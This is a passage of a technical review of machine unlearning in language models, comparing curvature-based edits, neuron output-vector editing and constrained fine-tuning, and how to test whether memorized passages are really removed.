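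The paper doesn't report how many of the new GSM8K errors are arithmetic errors. A direct test would be to correct each calculation as the edited model writes it and measure how much of the 22.8-point loss disappears.

The edit also damages some calculations more than others. On SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions, the edited model kept between 66% and 74% of its original score. If a GSM8K word problem needed three calculations that were each damaged this much, and the errors were independent, the model would keep at most 41% of its GSM8K score (0.74 cubed). It kept 66%, so the edit must damage many GSM8K calculations less than those in SimpleMath.

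### Rare facts

Merullo and colleagues tested how the K-FAC edit affected a model's recall of 26 kinds of facts. The edit hardly affected common ones, such as a country's largest city, but it lowered accuracy on questions about company chief executives by a relative 78%. A model that had answered 50 of 100 such questions correctly would now answer 11 correctly.

The ranking of relations from common to rare is approximate. It comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, and it orders relations by how consistently that model represents them, which correlates with frequency.

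### A spectrum from recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues arrange the tasks on a spectrum according to how much of its original performance the K-FAC-edited model kept:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

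They suggest that tasks near the top rely more on specialized, rarely used directions in the weights. Their activation measurements are consistent with this for the few tasks they show. Compared with ordinary text, arithmetic problems activate the flat directions more strongly than the sharp ones.

The percentages partly depend on question format. Guessing gets some multiple-choice answers right, so those scores can't fall to zero. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, the edited model kept 67% of its raw score but only about 43% of its advantage over guessing. The fairest comparisons use the same format, such as MMLU-Pro mathematics and computer science, or TriviaQA with and without the page. The percentages still differ widely within these pairs, so format can't be the whole explanation.

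### Would other damage do the same?

A model might lose arithmetic and rare facts first, no matter how it is damaged. Wang and Bagci (*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, 2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and three were standard compression methods. They then tested the models on 16 short-answer tasks.

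Within a model, different kinds of random damage made tasks fail in a similar order, with a median correlation of 0.90. Models lost rare facts before common ones under all seven kinds of damage, and each extra number in a sum made it more fragile. The sheep problem fits this pattern, because the edited model got two simple multiplications right but failed to add three numbers.

Wang and Bagci model the share $c$ of a task's above-chance score that survives as

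$$c = e^{-nh}$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is the task's fragility. They estimate $n$ from how quickly the task's score falls as the damage increases. They then compared it with the answer margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one in the undamaged model. In the median model, fragility fell with roughly the square of the margin, though the exponent ranged from 0.7 to 3.1. With a square law, if one task keeps 66% of its score, a task with twice the margin keeps about 90%. So a spectrum like the one above could arise simply because the model is more certain of some answers than others.

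BalancedSubnet hurt several reasoning tasks much more than factual recall, which is evidence against one universal order. But its search is designed to protect ordinary predictions, so the damage isn't random. Wang and Bagci also found that the shared order didn't extend reliably to long answers. GSM8K was more fragile under pruning than under noise in three of four models, so we can't use their results to predict where it should fall on the spectrum.

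They did not test the K-FAC edit, but a random-damage control like the one suggested earlier for recitation would help here too. It would add noise to the six edited matrices until perplexity reaches 22.84, then run the same benchmarks. If arithmetic and rare facts fell as much as they do under the K-FAC edit, the spectrum would show how fragile these abilities are, not that they resemble memorization.

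### Is arithmetic memorized?

Even if the K-FAC edit harms arithmetic more than noise would, the model may not have memorized its sums. Merullo and colleagues allow that a 7B model might remember individual arithmetic problems, or might calculate with precise mechanisms that ordinary text rarely activates. Goodfire compares the first to people's reliance on multiplication tables. Either would produce flat directions, because few tokens in ordinary text involve sums.

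Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, does have a precise mechanism for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), including Merullo, traced it to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The model represents a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers, and separate groups of neurons add the remainders. For 6 + 8, the answer's remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Together with the remainders for the larger numbers, these identify 14.

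The same neurons help with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the intermediate sum from the month question, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This looks more like a reusable procedure than a list of memorized sums.

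The account is incomplete. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges that the team had to make the signals many times stronger than normal to change the model's answers by adjusting these remainders. The study also didn't measure the curvature of these neurons or look for them in OLMo-2. Llama's later layers turn the sum into the final answer. If OLMo-2 works similarly, an edit to layers 23 to 25 might disrupt that step and leave the addition intact.

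Arithmetic may also fall somewhere between procedure and memory. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a pattern, such as a result in a certain range or two identical inputs, and many neurons together produce the answer. Switching these neurons off badly damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities largely unaffected.

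### Telling memory from machinery

Because OLMo's training data are public, researchers could test whether the model remembers individual sums. If it does, sums that appear often in the data should survive the K-FAC edit better than equally difficult rare ones. Wang and Bagci ran a similar test on facts by counting how often each answer appeared in Dolma. As a control, they had models look up three-digit codes in the prompt, and frequency barely mattered in that task. If the edit instead damages a procedure, the errors should follow a pattern. For example, a model that could no longer compute remainders after division by 10 would often get the last digit wrong in both common and rare sums.

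Another test would be to apply the K-FAC edit to Llama 3.1 8B, whose addition neurons have already been located. If the edit disrupts those neurons, the model should get worse at questions about months and weekdays as well as at ordinary sums. A model that had lost only memorized sums might still answer the month and weekday questions if it could add in another way.

Retraining could also help show what the model lost. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test that splits 81 additions into 57 for retraining and 24 for testing. If a model trained on the 57 correct sums also recovers the other 24, it has relearned addition. If it recovers only the 57, it has relearned just those answers. Using this test on the K-FAC edit would require a comparison with a model that never learned to add, because the retraining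 itself might teach the rule.

### Can training restore the lost skills?

Goodfire suggests applying the K-FAC edit and then training a few useful abilities back in, but no one seems to have published a test of this. The closest evidence comes from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, in which Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models. The pruned models made similar mistakes. One reasoned correctly through a problem about a farmer's eggs but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. The team then retrained every remaining weight on GSM8K solutions generated by the unpruned models.

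| Model | GSM8K, unpruned | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Recovery after the K-FAC edit might be easier, because the edit leaves every layer in place and the model still solves 44.7% of the problems. But retraining could also restore memorized text to the edited matrices, so anyone who tries it should measure recitation again afterward.

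### Stronger models

The benchmark losses were measured on a single 7B model, which solved only two thirds of GSM8K before the edit. Merullo and colleagues also edited the 1B model but published no comparable benchmark scores for it, so how the losses change with model size is unknown, even between these two.

Wang and Bagci found that short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model as in smaller Qwen models. If the K-FAC edit behaves like other damage, rare facts would probably be among the first losses in larger models too. How much a larger model would lose is harder to predict. It may do arithmetic with higher confidence, which would help that ability survive, but the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that it would also have a larger number of rare skills to lose.

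Stronger models also tend to write longer solutions, which have more steps where a small error can do harm. If an edited model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error only 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent and never corrected. A calculator could prevent many of these mistakes. A search tool might make up for some of the lost facts, because the edited OLMo-2 could still answer most trivia questions when it had the right page.

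## Can an edit erase one chosen text and spare the rest?

A publisher may want one chapter removed from a model without making the model worse at arithmetic. The K-FAC edit can't be that selective, because it deletes whatever parts of the weights ordinary text rarely uses. Methods that start from the chosen passage could in principle do less harm. Some change the output of a few neurons that help produce the passage. Others train the model to predict the passage badly, but restrict the weight changes to directions that hardly affect its predictions on other text.

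### Lowering the score of a single token

The down matrix of an MLP layer has one column for each entry in the layer's longer list. Researchers call each entry, together with its column, a neuron. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and column $v_i$, the layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

So a neuron always adds the same output vector, scaled by how active it is.

The model's final matrix has a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Apart from a normalization step, the token's score is the dot product of $u_t$ and the last activation, so $u_t^\top v_i$ estimates how much neuron $i$ directly raises that score per unit of its activation. An edit can lower this product without switching the neuron off.

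*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) used this idea to remove email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. The method targets only the two rarest tokens in each, since anyone trying to extract an address needs all of it. For each target token, it finds the layers whose output ranks the token highly. Among the neurons most active on the prompt, it picks those whose output vectors are most strongly associated with the token. It converts each of these vectors into scores for the whole vocabulary, lowers the token's score, and converts the scores back into a vector. It repeats this, lowering the score further each time, until the token falls to a chosen rank.

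Researchers found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorized. They removed 50 at a time and checked whether the model could still reproduce the others. After they removed 50 email addresses, it still reproduced 65.7% of the rest, compared with only 30.9% for web addresses. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam, stayed at about 62% and so didn't reveal this damage. For the web addresses, the researchers had reused the settings tuned for email addresses, and better settings might have spared more.

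The removal was also incomplete. On a scale where 100 means that, for every address, at least one target token had dropped out of the model's 100 most likely candidates, REVS scored 59.7 on email addresses and 78.2 on web addresses. It did much better on invented social security numbers that the model had been fine-tuned to memorize, scoring 98.9 and sparing 82.2% of the other numbers. Planted text may again be easier to remove than text memorized in pretraining.

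### Output Vector Editing

Hakimi and colleagues edit the same vectors, but decide differently how far to move them and where in the passage to intervene. Suppose the aim is to change neuron $i$'s score for token $t$ by $\delta$ and leave its scores for all other tokens alone. This is usually impossible. In OLMo-7B, the model they mainly used, an output vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,304 entries, so no change to the vector can set every score independently. Their method, Output Vector Editing (OVE), takes the change that comes closest in squared error:

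$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_z \lVert W_U^\top z - \delta e_t \rVert^2 = \delta\,(W_U W_U^\top)^{-1} u_t$$

The columns of $W_U$ are the token vectors minus their average, and $e_t$ is a vector with 1 at token $t$ and 0 elsewhere. A single REVS step solves the same least-squares problem, except for the normalization.

The edit achieves only a fraction $c_t$ of the requested change:

$$c_t = u_t^\top (W_U W_U^\top)^{-1} u_t$$

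These fractions add up to 4,096 over the whole vocabulary, so they average about 8%. This helps explain why OVE's target is a new contribution 20 times as large as the old one and with the opposite sign. If the neuron originally raised the token's score, its actual contribution becomes $1 - 21c_t$ times what it was.

Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the score of the next word. The target set by OVE is −40, a change of −42, and the edit achieves a fraction $c_t$ of that change. If $c_t = 0.2$, the score falls by 8.4 and the neuron now contributes −6.4. If $c_t = 0.04$, the score falls by only 1.68 and the neuron still adds 0.32. The contribution becomes negative only if $c_t$ exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048. In tests with edits at one position, all 28 passages with a typical $c_t$ below 0.05 stayed recoverable, compared with 43% of those at 0.20 or above.

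To choose neurons, OVE first selects up to five layers whose output scores the target at least a fifth as high as the top token. In each layer, it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the activation leaving the layer. It then keeps only the neurons whose output vectors rank the target among their 50 highest or 50 lowest tokens.

Each passage continuation has 20 tokens, and the method can intervene at any of them except common function words, punctuation and single letters. For each position $j$, it predicts how much the edit would lower the target's score, $R_j$, and divides by the size of the weight change:

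$$E_j = \frac{R_j}{\lVert \Delta W_j \rVert_F}$$

It edits the position with the highest $E_j$, recalculates everything on the edited model, and repeats until it reaches its limit of 5 or 20 vector updates.

The choice of position strongly affects how many passages remain recoverable. With at most five updates at one position, 50.0% of passages were still recoverable when the position was chosen for the highest $E_j$, compared with 63.7% for the first eligible token and 80.8% for the rarest token. Rare tokens tend to have a low $c_t$, which makes them hard to suppress this way. REVS also favors rare tokens, but it keeps editing until the token reaches the desired rank, so a low $c_t$ may be less of a problem for it.

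### More decoding reverses the ranking

Hakimi and colleagues searched 10 million sentences from Dolma for memorized passages. They first ran a quick screen, giving the model the true text up to each token and checking its next prediction, which produced 6,831 candidates. They then had the model write all 20 tokens by itself, and counted a passage as memorized if the output scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared short token sequences. Of the candidates, 634 passed this test, including 336 that the model reproduced exactly.

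After each edit, the researchers generated 21 continuations: one by greedy decoding, five by beam search (which keeps several promising continuations at once), and 15 by sampling. They counted a passage as recovered if any continuation reached the same threshold. They restored the original weights before editing the next passage.

| Edit | Updates per passage | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered in 21 outputs | Damage to other uses of the tokens |
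|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, one position | 2.81 | 41.01% | 63.56% | 7.11% |
| OVE, budget of 5 | 4.99 | 14.51% | 24.45% | 19.31% |
| OVE, budget of 20 | 19.41 | 1.10% | 2.05% | 53.34% |
| REVS | 376.01 | 12.62% | 32.02% | 4.06% |

Under greedy decoding, REVS looks slightly better than OVE with five updates. With 21 outputs per passage, OVE does better by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 12.2). Hakimi and colleagues then generated 55 more outputs per passage for a subset of 100 passages. Recovery rose from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for OVE.

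One likely reason is that Hakimi and colleagues' version of REVS edits only one position per passage, so a sampled continuation has to get past only one suppressed token. OVE makes five updates, so it can usually edit more than one position. The original REVS targets two tokens and might have done better. Hakimi and colleagues also didn't tune REVS for each model, and they had used 240 of the 634 passages while developing OVE. The reversal between decoding tests is therefore more convincing than the exact size of OVE's lead.

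Beam search can find text that greedy decoding misses. One variant of OVE steers the model toward ending its output. With this variant, greedy decoding stopped immediately on a passage from *Paradise Lost*, but a search with five beams still returned all 20 tokens exactly.

Hakimi and colleagues ran a random control, which is missing for the K-FAC edit. When they applied OVE's suppression rule to randomly chosen neurons, at least 99.8% of passages remained recoverable. When they set the neurons that OVE chose under the five-update budget to zero, 71.9% remained recoverable. OVE's success therefore depends on both which neurons it edits and how it changes their output vectors.

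### Forgetting a passage or losing a word

An edited neuron adds its new output vector whenever any text activates it, not just the target text. To measure the effect on other texts, Hakimi and colleagues collected sentences in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the target tokens. OVE with five updates made 19.31% of those predictions wrong, compared with 4.06% for REVS. With 20 updates, OVE made more than half of them wrong.

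In a severe example, the text named the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the unedited model gave "de" a probability of about 93% after "Mishcon". An edit aimed at an unrelated passage reduced that probability to practically zero, which is closer to suppressing a word in certain contexts than to forgetting a passage.

These errors barely affect scores on general tests. After one request with five updates, average accuracy on three benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. Like the lost web addresses, the errors show up only in tests on text similar to the target.

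The side effects also accumulate. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 requests to the same model without restoring the weights, in three different orders. At five updates per request, perplexity on ordinary text, initially 16.59, rose by an average of 1.30 after 50 requests and by 52.88 after 100. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell by 15.3 points. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.10 after 100 requests, but left 26.0% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for OVE.

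The three orders behind the average gave very different results. OVE raised perplexity by 1.51, 49.47 and 107.65, although the requests were the same. Someone who processes deletion requests as they arrive can't choose a favourable order. By comparison, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by about 3.3 when it targeted 505 passages in Pythia 6.9B at once. The models and tests differ, but a joint edit seems better suited to a long list of passages than a series of OVE edits.

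Although OVE had made only roughly 500 updates after 100 requests, the total distance the weights had moved was about four times as large as with REVS (13.78 against 3.27).

### The advantage does not carry over

On three other models, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than OVE did with either budget:

| Model | OVE, budget of 5 | OVE, budget of 20 | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
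| OLMo-1B | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% |

The formula for $c_t$ may explain the poor results on the two small models. The average fraction is the number of entries in the activation divided by the size of the vocabulary. OLMo-1B's activations have 2,048 entries and SmolLM-360M's have 960, so their averages are only about 4% and 2%, below the 4.8% needed to reverse a neuron's contribution. OVE selects positions with higher fractions, but these models have fewer good ones, and Hakimi and colleagues used the same strength for every model. This can't explain the weaker result on Llama 2, where the average is about 13%.

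On Llama 2, REVS suppressed more text than OVE but did much more harm to ordinary predictions. A single REVS request raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.87 on average, which multiplies perplexity by 2.4, while OVE with five updates left the loss almost unchanged. Part of the problem was that REVS was set to push tokens to a rank between 30,000 and 45,000, although Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries. With adjusted ranks, REVS left 21.3% recoverable and still raised the loss by 0.56. On SmolLM-360M, REVS suppressed more text than OVE and did less harm to ordinary predictions, so neither method is consistently better.

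### Training only in flat directions

When OVE calculates an update, it tries to protect the scores of other tokens but doesn't account for which other texts activate the neuron. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name for changing facts in a model. The method uses a sample of other text to decide which weight changes are safe. It tries to minimize the loss on the desired edits while keeping the model's predictions on the sample almost unchanged.

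The method estimates curvature on the sample with K-FAC and then trains on the edits. Before each training step, it removes the high-curvature components from the gradient. In the notation used for the K-FAC edit, with $Q$ for the gradient of one weight matrix, the result is

$$Q' = U_G\big((U_G^\top Q\, U_A) \odot M\big) U_A^\top$$

The mask $M$ has a 1 for each pair of eigenvectors with low curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and a 0 for every other pair. The K-FAC edit deletes the low-curvature components of the weights, whereas CrispEdit keeps them and adds changes to them.

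CrispEdit also avoids the usual assumption that training has brought the loss gradient close to zero, which may not hold for a large language model. Ikram and colleagues instead measure how far the edited model's predictions move from the original model's. This distance is zero before the edit and cannot be negative, so its gradient at the original weights is zero however long the model has trained.

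In testing, the method wrote 3,000 facts into Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the prompt included a question-and-answer context, the edited model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without that context, the rates were 57.4% for the edited model and 9.9% after fine-tuning. The edited model's GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 50.0%. A curvature estimate from as few as 100 text samples was enough to protect general abilities.

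These edits add facts rather than remove text, but they show that weight directions in which the loss on ordinary text is flat can store a lot of specific information.

### Why flat directions suit both jobs

If a model's predictions on ordinary text hardly depend on a direction, an edit can delete what is stored there or write something new without changing those predictions much. The chosen passage may still depend heavily on that direction.

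Take the earlier example of 10,000 texts, one of which has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other text uses. Moving the weights by 0.5 in that direction raises the loss on this text by about 12.5 and leaves the others alone. Along a shared direction where every text has a curvature of 1, the same move raises every loss by 0.125. Getting an increase of 12.5 on the chosen text would require moving ten times as far and would raise every other loss by 12.5 too. (The quadratic estimate isn't reliable for such large changes, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers.)

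The K-FAC edit removes all the flat directions in a few matrices. A targeted edit follows the gradient on the chosen passage, which mainly points along directions that the passage uses. This edit should therefore do less harm to other rarely used knowledge, although the constraint doesn't protect skills that the text sample doesn't cover.

This also suggests a test that Ikram and colleagues didn't run. If CrispEdit stores new facts in flat directions, deleting those directions afterwards should remove the new facts before it removes common older ones.

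### CurvDelta and its low-rank form

Xiao and colleagues use the same idea in CurvDelta, which they tested on both learning and forgetting. It sets aside the leading eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$, up to a chosen share $\gamma$ of each matrix's total eigenvalues. If $U_{G,h}$ and $U_{A,h}$ hold those leading eigenvectors, the projections that remove them are

$$P_G = I - U_{G,h}U_{G,h}^\top, \qquad P_A = I - U_{A,h}U_{A,h}^\top$$

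Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $D$, and the model receives the change

$$\Delta W = P_G\, D\, P_A$$

The projection on the left removes changes to sensitive output directions, and the one on the right removes changes that respond to common inputs.

In the two-by-two example used for the K-FAC edit, the gradient eigenvalues were 1 and 0.5 and the activation eigenvalues were 0.1 and 4. Suppose training would add 1 to all four entries, for a predicted loss increase of 3.075. With $\gamma = 0.6$, CurvDelta blocks changes to the first row and the second column, so only the lower-left entry changes and the predicted increase is 0.025. At the same setting, CrispEdit blocks only the upper-right entry, which has the largest curvature, and the predicted increase is 1.075. CurvDelta keeps the predicted increase smaller but leaves fewer entries available for the edit.

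Where the methods apply the projection also matters. CrispEdit projects the gradient, but common optimizers such as Adam then rescale each weight's step separately. Suppose the safe change is to raise one weight and lower another by the same amount. If the optimizer halves the second step, the change is no longer safe because it includes some movement of both weights in the same direction. CurvDelta projects the accumulated change, so it stays within the flat space whatever the optimizer does.

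In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, Xiao and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions on retained text had drifted. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The drift was 0.75 for CrispEdit, 0.62 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.15 for CurvDelta. CurvDelta took 1,004 seconds, compared with 2,482 for CrispEdit and 537 for ordinary fine-tuning.

CurvLoRA is a cheaper version based on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that writes the weight change as a product of two thin matrices, $XY$. CurvLoRA projects both:

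$$\Delta W = (P_G X)(Y P_A)$$

A rank-32 change to a gate matrix in OLMo-2 7B would need about 480,000 trainable numbers instead of 45 million. In the same test on Llama 3.2 3B, CurvLoRA's drift was 0.013, compared with 0.043 for plain LoRA.

Fisher information can also set the starting point for a low-rank edit. FILA, which Sungmin Cha and colleagues introduced in 2025, and the related VILA initialize the thin matrices using estimates of how much more each weight matters to the forget set than to the retain set. These estimates are similar to the ratio in selective synaptic dampening. Unlike the projections in CurvLoRA, though, the initialization doesn't restrict later updates.

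### A bound far below the measured drift

Adding CurvDelta's bound over all edited matrices gives a limit on how far the predictions on retained text should move:

$$\text{drift} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_l \kappa_l \lVert \Delta W_l \rVert_F^2$$

For each matrix $l$, $\kappa_l$ is the highest curvature that the projections still allow. With the limit, a developer could set a tolerance in advance and stop training before the edit exceeded it.

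In every test of CurvLoRA, the measured drift was at least about 2,400 times this bound. With the most cautious settings, the bound was about 0.000000012 and the drift was 0.013, about a million times as large. The mathematics is still correct, because the bound holds only if the loss is quadratic and K-FAC describes the curvature exactly. Real training evidently doesn't meet those conditions.

The bound is still useful for choosing settings. At a given learning rate, blocking more of the leading directions lowered both the bound and the drift, while higher learning rates raised both. But the bound can't show that an edit has left other text unaffected.

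### Forgetting a set of books

MUSE Books tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping what it knows from a fan encyclopedia about them. Its scores measure word overlap with the true continuation or answer, so a verbatim score of 11.6 doesn't mean the model recites 11.6% of the passages. Even the reference model, retrained without the novels, scores 14.2, since different continuations share some words by chance.

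Xiao and colleagues tried three training objectives. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set without limit and lowers it on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO push less hard as the forgotten text becomes less likely. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Objective | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of the forgotten books | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 99.7 | 46.6 | 69.1 |
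| Retrained reference | – | 14.2 | 29.5 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | SimNPO | 23.3 | 27.6 | 46.8 |
| VILA | SimNPO | 29.8 | 34.8 | 59.0 |
| CrispEdit | SimNPO | 14.3 | 29.2 | 53.8 |
| CurvLoRA | SimNPO | 20.0 | 31.2 | 57.6 |
| CurvDelta | SimNPO | 11.6 | 32.1 | 55.8 |
| CrispEdit | NPO | 13.3 | 29.0 | 59.2 |
| CurvDelta | NPO | 6.3 | 16.2 | 51.3 |
| CrispEdit | GradDiff | 88.7 | 39.6 | 60.8 |
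| CurvDelta | GradDiff | 0.5 | 39.7 | 65.5 |

With SimNPO, CurvDelta nearly eliminated verbatim recall of the novels, but the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell by 13.3 points. That score was still 9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The retrained reference model lost only half a point, so a model can forget the novels without losing much of what it knows from the encyclopedia.

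Xiao and colleagues highlight CurvDelta's verbatim score as the lowest in the SimNPO comparison. But CrispEdit with NPO is closer to the retrained reference than CurvDelta with SimNPO on all three measures. CurvDelta with GradDiff scored highest on retained knowledge of any edit in the table. Its verbatim score of 0.5 is suspiciously low, though, and it still scored higher than the retrained model on knowledge of the forgotten books. The edit seems to have removed the books' wording but left much of their content, which might be acceptable for a copyright complaint about recitation.

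VILA's results depended heavily on the objective. With NPO, its verbatim score was still 97.3. GradDiff lowered that score to 0.6, but retained knowledge also fell sharply, to 21.6.

### Forgetting invented authors

The results are better on TOFU, which tests how well models forget some of a set of invented authors. Its main measure is the p-value of a test comparing the edited model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with a retrained model's. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, though this doesn't prove the two behave the same.

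CurvDelta with SimNPO reached a p-value of about 0.8 when used to remove 5% of the authors from Llama 3.1 8B. The edited model's general score was 63.3, almost identical to the retrained model's 63.2. At 10%, the p-value fell to about 0.08, but the general score was still 63.2, compared with 42.0 for CrispEdit and 38.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

With GradDiff, CurvDelta's p-value was around $10^{-101}$ even for the smaller forget set. The edited model gave the forgotten answers almost zero probability, while the retrained model gave them 10.8%. The projection protects other text but doesn't determine when training should stop. A bounded objective helps, and might have helped BalancedSubnet too.

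Xiao and colleagues also used TOFU to test their choice of directions. On Llama 3.2 3B, they replaced the flat directions with the same number of random directions, and then with high-curvature ones. Both alternatives lowered the general score at the highest learning rate and still made the model forget less than the edit in flat directions did.

The weaker forgetting fits the idea that what the model had learned about the forgotten authors depended mainly on directions that the retained text hardly used. If flat directions were merely harmless places to change the weights, restricting training to them should protect other abilities but wouldn't obviously help the model forget. However, the model had learned about those authors recently, through fine-tuning, and the control didn't measure verbatim recall. The same comparison on MUSE would better test whether the explanation also holds for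 passages that a model can recite.

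## How can anyone tell that a passage is really gone?

Nobody can search a model's weights for a sentence, so the evidence that an edit removed a passage comes mostly from failed attempts to get it back. How much a failure proves depends on how thorough the attempt was. These are the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Access needed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match under greedy decoding | outputs | near-copies, and text that sampling would reach |
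| Many sampled outputs | outputs | rarer outputs, and other prompts |
| Changed prompts | outputs | prompts that nobody tried |
| Probability compared with unseen text | token probabilities | memorized text that these prompts don't bring out |
| Further training, or rounding the weights | weights | information that other training would bring back |
| Comparison with a retrained reference | weights and a second training run | differences that the chosen measures miss |

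Merullo and colleagues tested their OLMo-2 edits with greedy decoding and one kind of changed prompt. Nobody appears to have published results of the other tests for the K-FAC edit.

### Near-copies

An edited model can pass an exact-match test while still reproducing the passage with a single space wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* shows how common such near-copies are in unedited models. For 1,606 stretches of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B has less than a 0.1% chance of producing the exact next 50 tokens but a higher chance of producing them with up to five token edits. For one of these, it has a 78% chance of producing a near-copy, which typically differs in the spacing around a dash.

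The same paper tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The sampling column counts passages that the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing:

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits in 50 | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The usual test (top left) finds less than a quarter of the passages that the widest test finds. Match rates on unseen articles stayed near zero, so coincidence doesn't explain the near-copies.

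Adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is impossible, because there are more than a trillion ways to replace two tokens in a 50-token passage. The paper's method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies among the results. The total is a lower bound on the risk. Finding it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, so a developer could easily do it before and after an edit.

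### Sampling many times

Suppose an edited model has a 1% chance of reciting a passage each time someone samples from it. If $p$ is that chance, the probability of seeing the passage at least once in $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage in each random sample, 100 samples have a 63% chance of finding it, and it takes 299 samples to reach 95%. The tests of Output Vector Editing, in which wider decoding reversed a ranking, used only 15 random samples per passage, which would find such a passage 14% of the time.

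Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) based a measure on this formula in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. It requires no sampling, because one pass of the model over the true text gives the probability of each token, and the product of these probabilities is $p$.

In one example, greedy decoding from Pythia 12B matches the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, then goes wrong because the model ranks the true next token second. It would have ranked all the remaining tokens first. Sampling produces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so ten samples have an 83% chance of including it.

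On 10,000 emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04%. Pythia 1B recited more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling. As a control, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 samples per prompt, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

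Controls matter even more when the target is a short answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled repeatedly from models that had supposedly forgotten some of the invented authors in TOFU. The table shows how often at least one answer to a question was correct:

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
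| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 62.2% |

They conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the retrained reference model was never trained on these authors, and it got 62.2% of the questions right within 128 tries, so many of the answers must be guessable. In a similar test on news articles, one question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model also produced the right answer, 669, within 64 samples.

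NPO's excess over the reference is the better measure of what it left behind. That excess grew from 3.7 points with one sample to 12.3 points with 128, so repeated sampling revealed something that a single answer missed. BLUR-NPO stayed below the reference throughout, so its 55.2% is poor evidence of a leak.

The sampling settings also affect the result. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together hold 20% of the probability, extra samples hardly increased the leakage on TOFU. The settings can also distort computed probabilities. If only the 40 most probable tokens are allowed at each step, as in the email tests, an edit that pushes one token of a passage to 41st place reduces the passage's measured probability to zero, even if it changes nothing else.

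### Changing the prompt

A model that no longer completes a passage from its usual opening may still complete it from a different one. Huang and colleagues applied three older removal methods to 50-token continuations that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized, then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each. Some prompts started later in the passage or included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. Others replaced a word with a similar one. The researchers recorded the longest stretch of the original that the model produced from any prompt.

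Merullo and colleagues ran the shifted-prompt part of this test on OLMo-2, with 48-token continuations. These are the average match lengths, in tokens:

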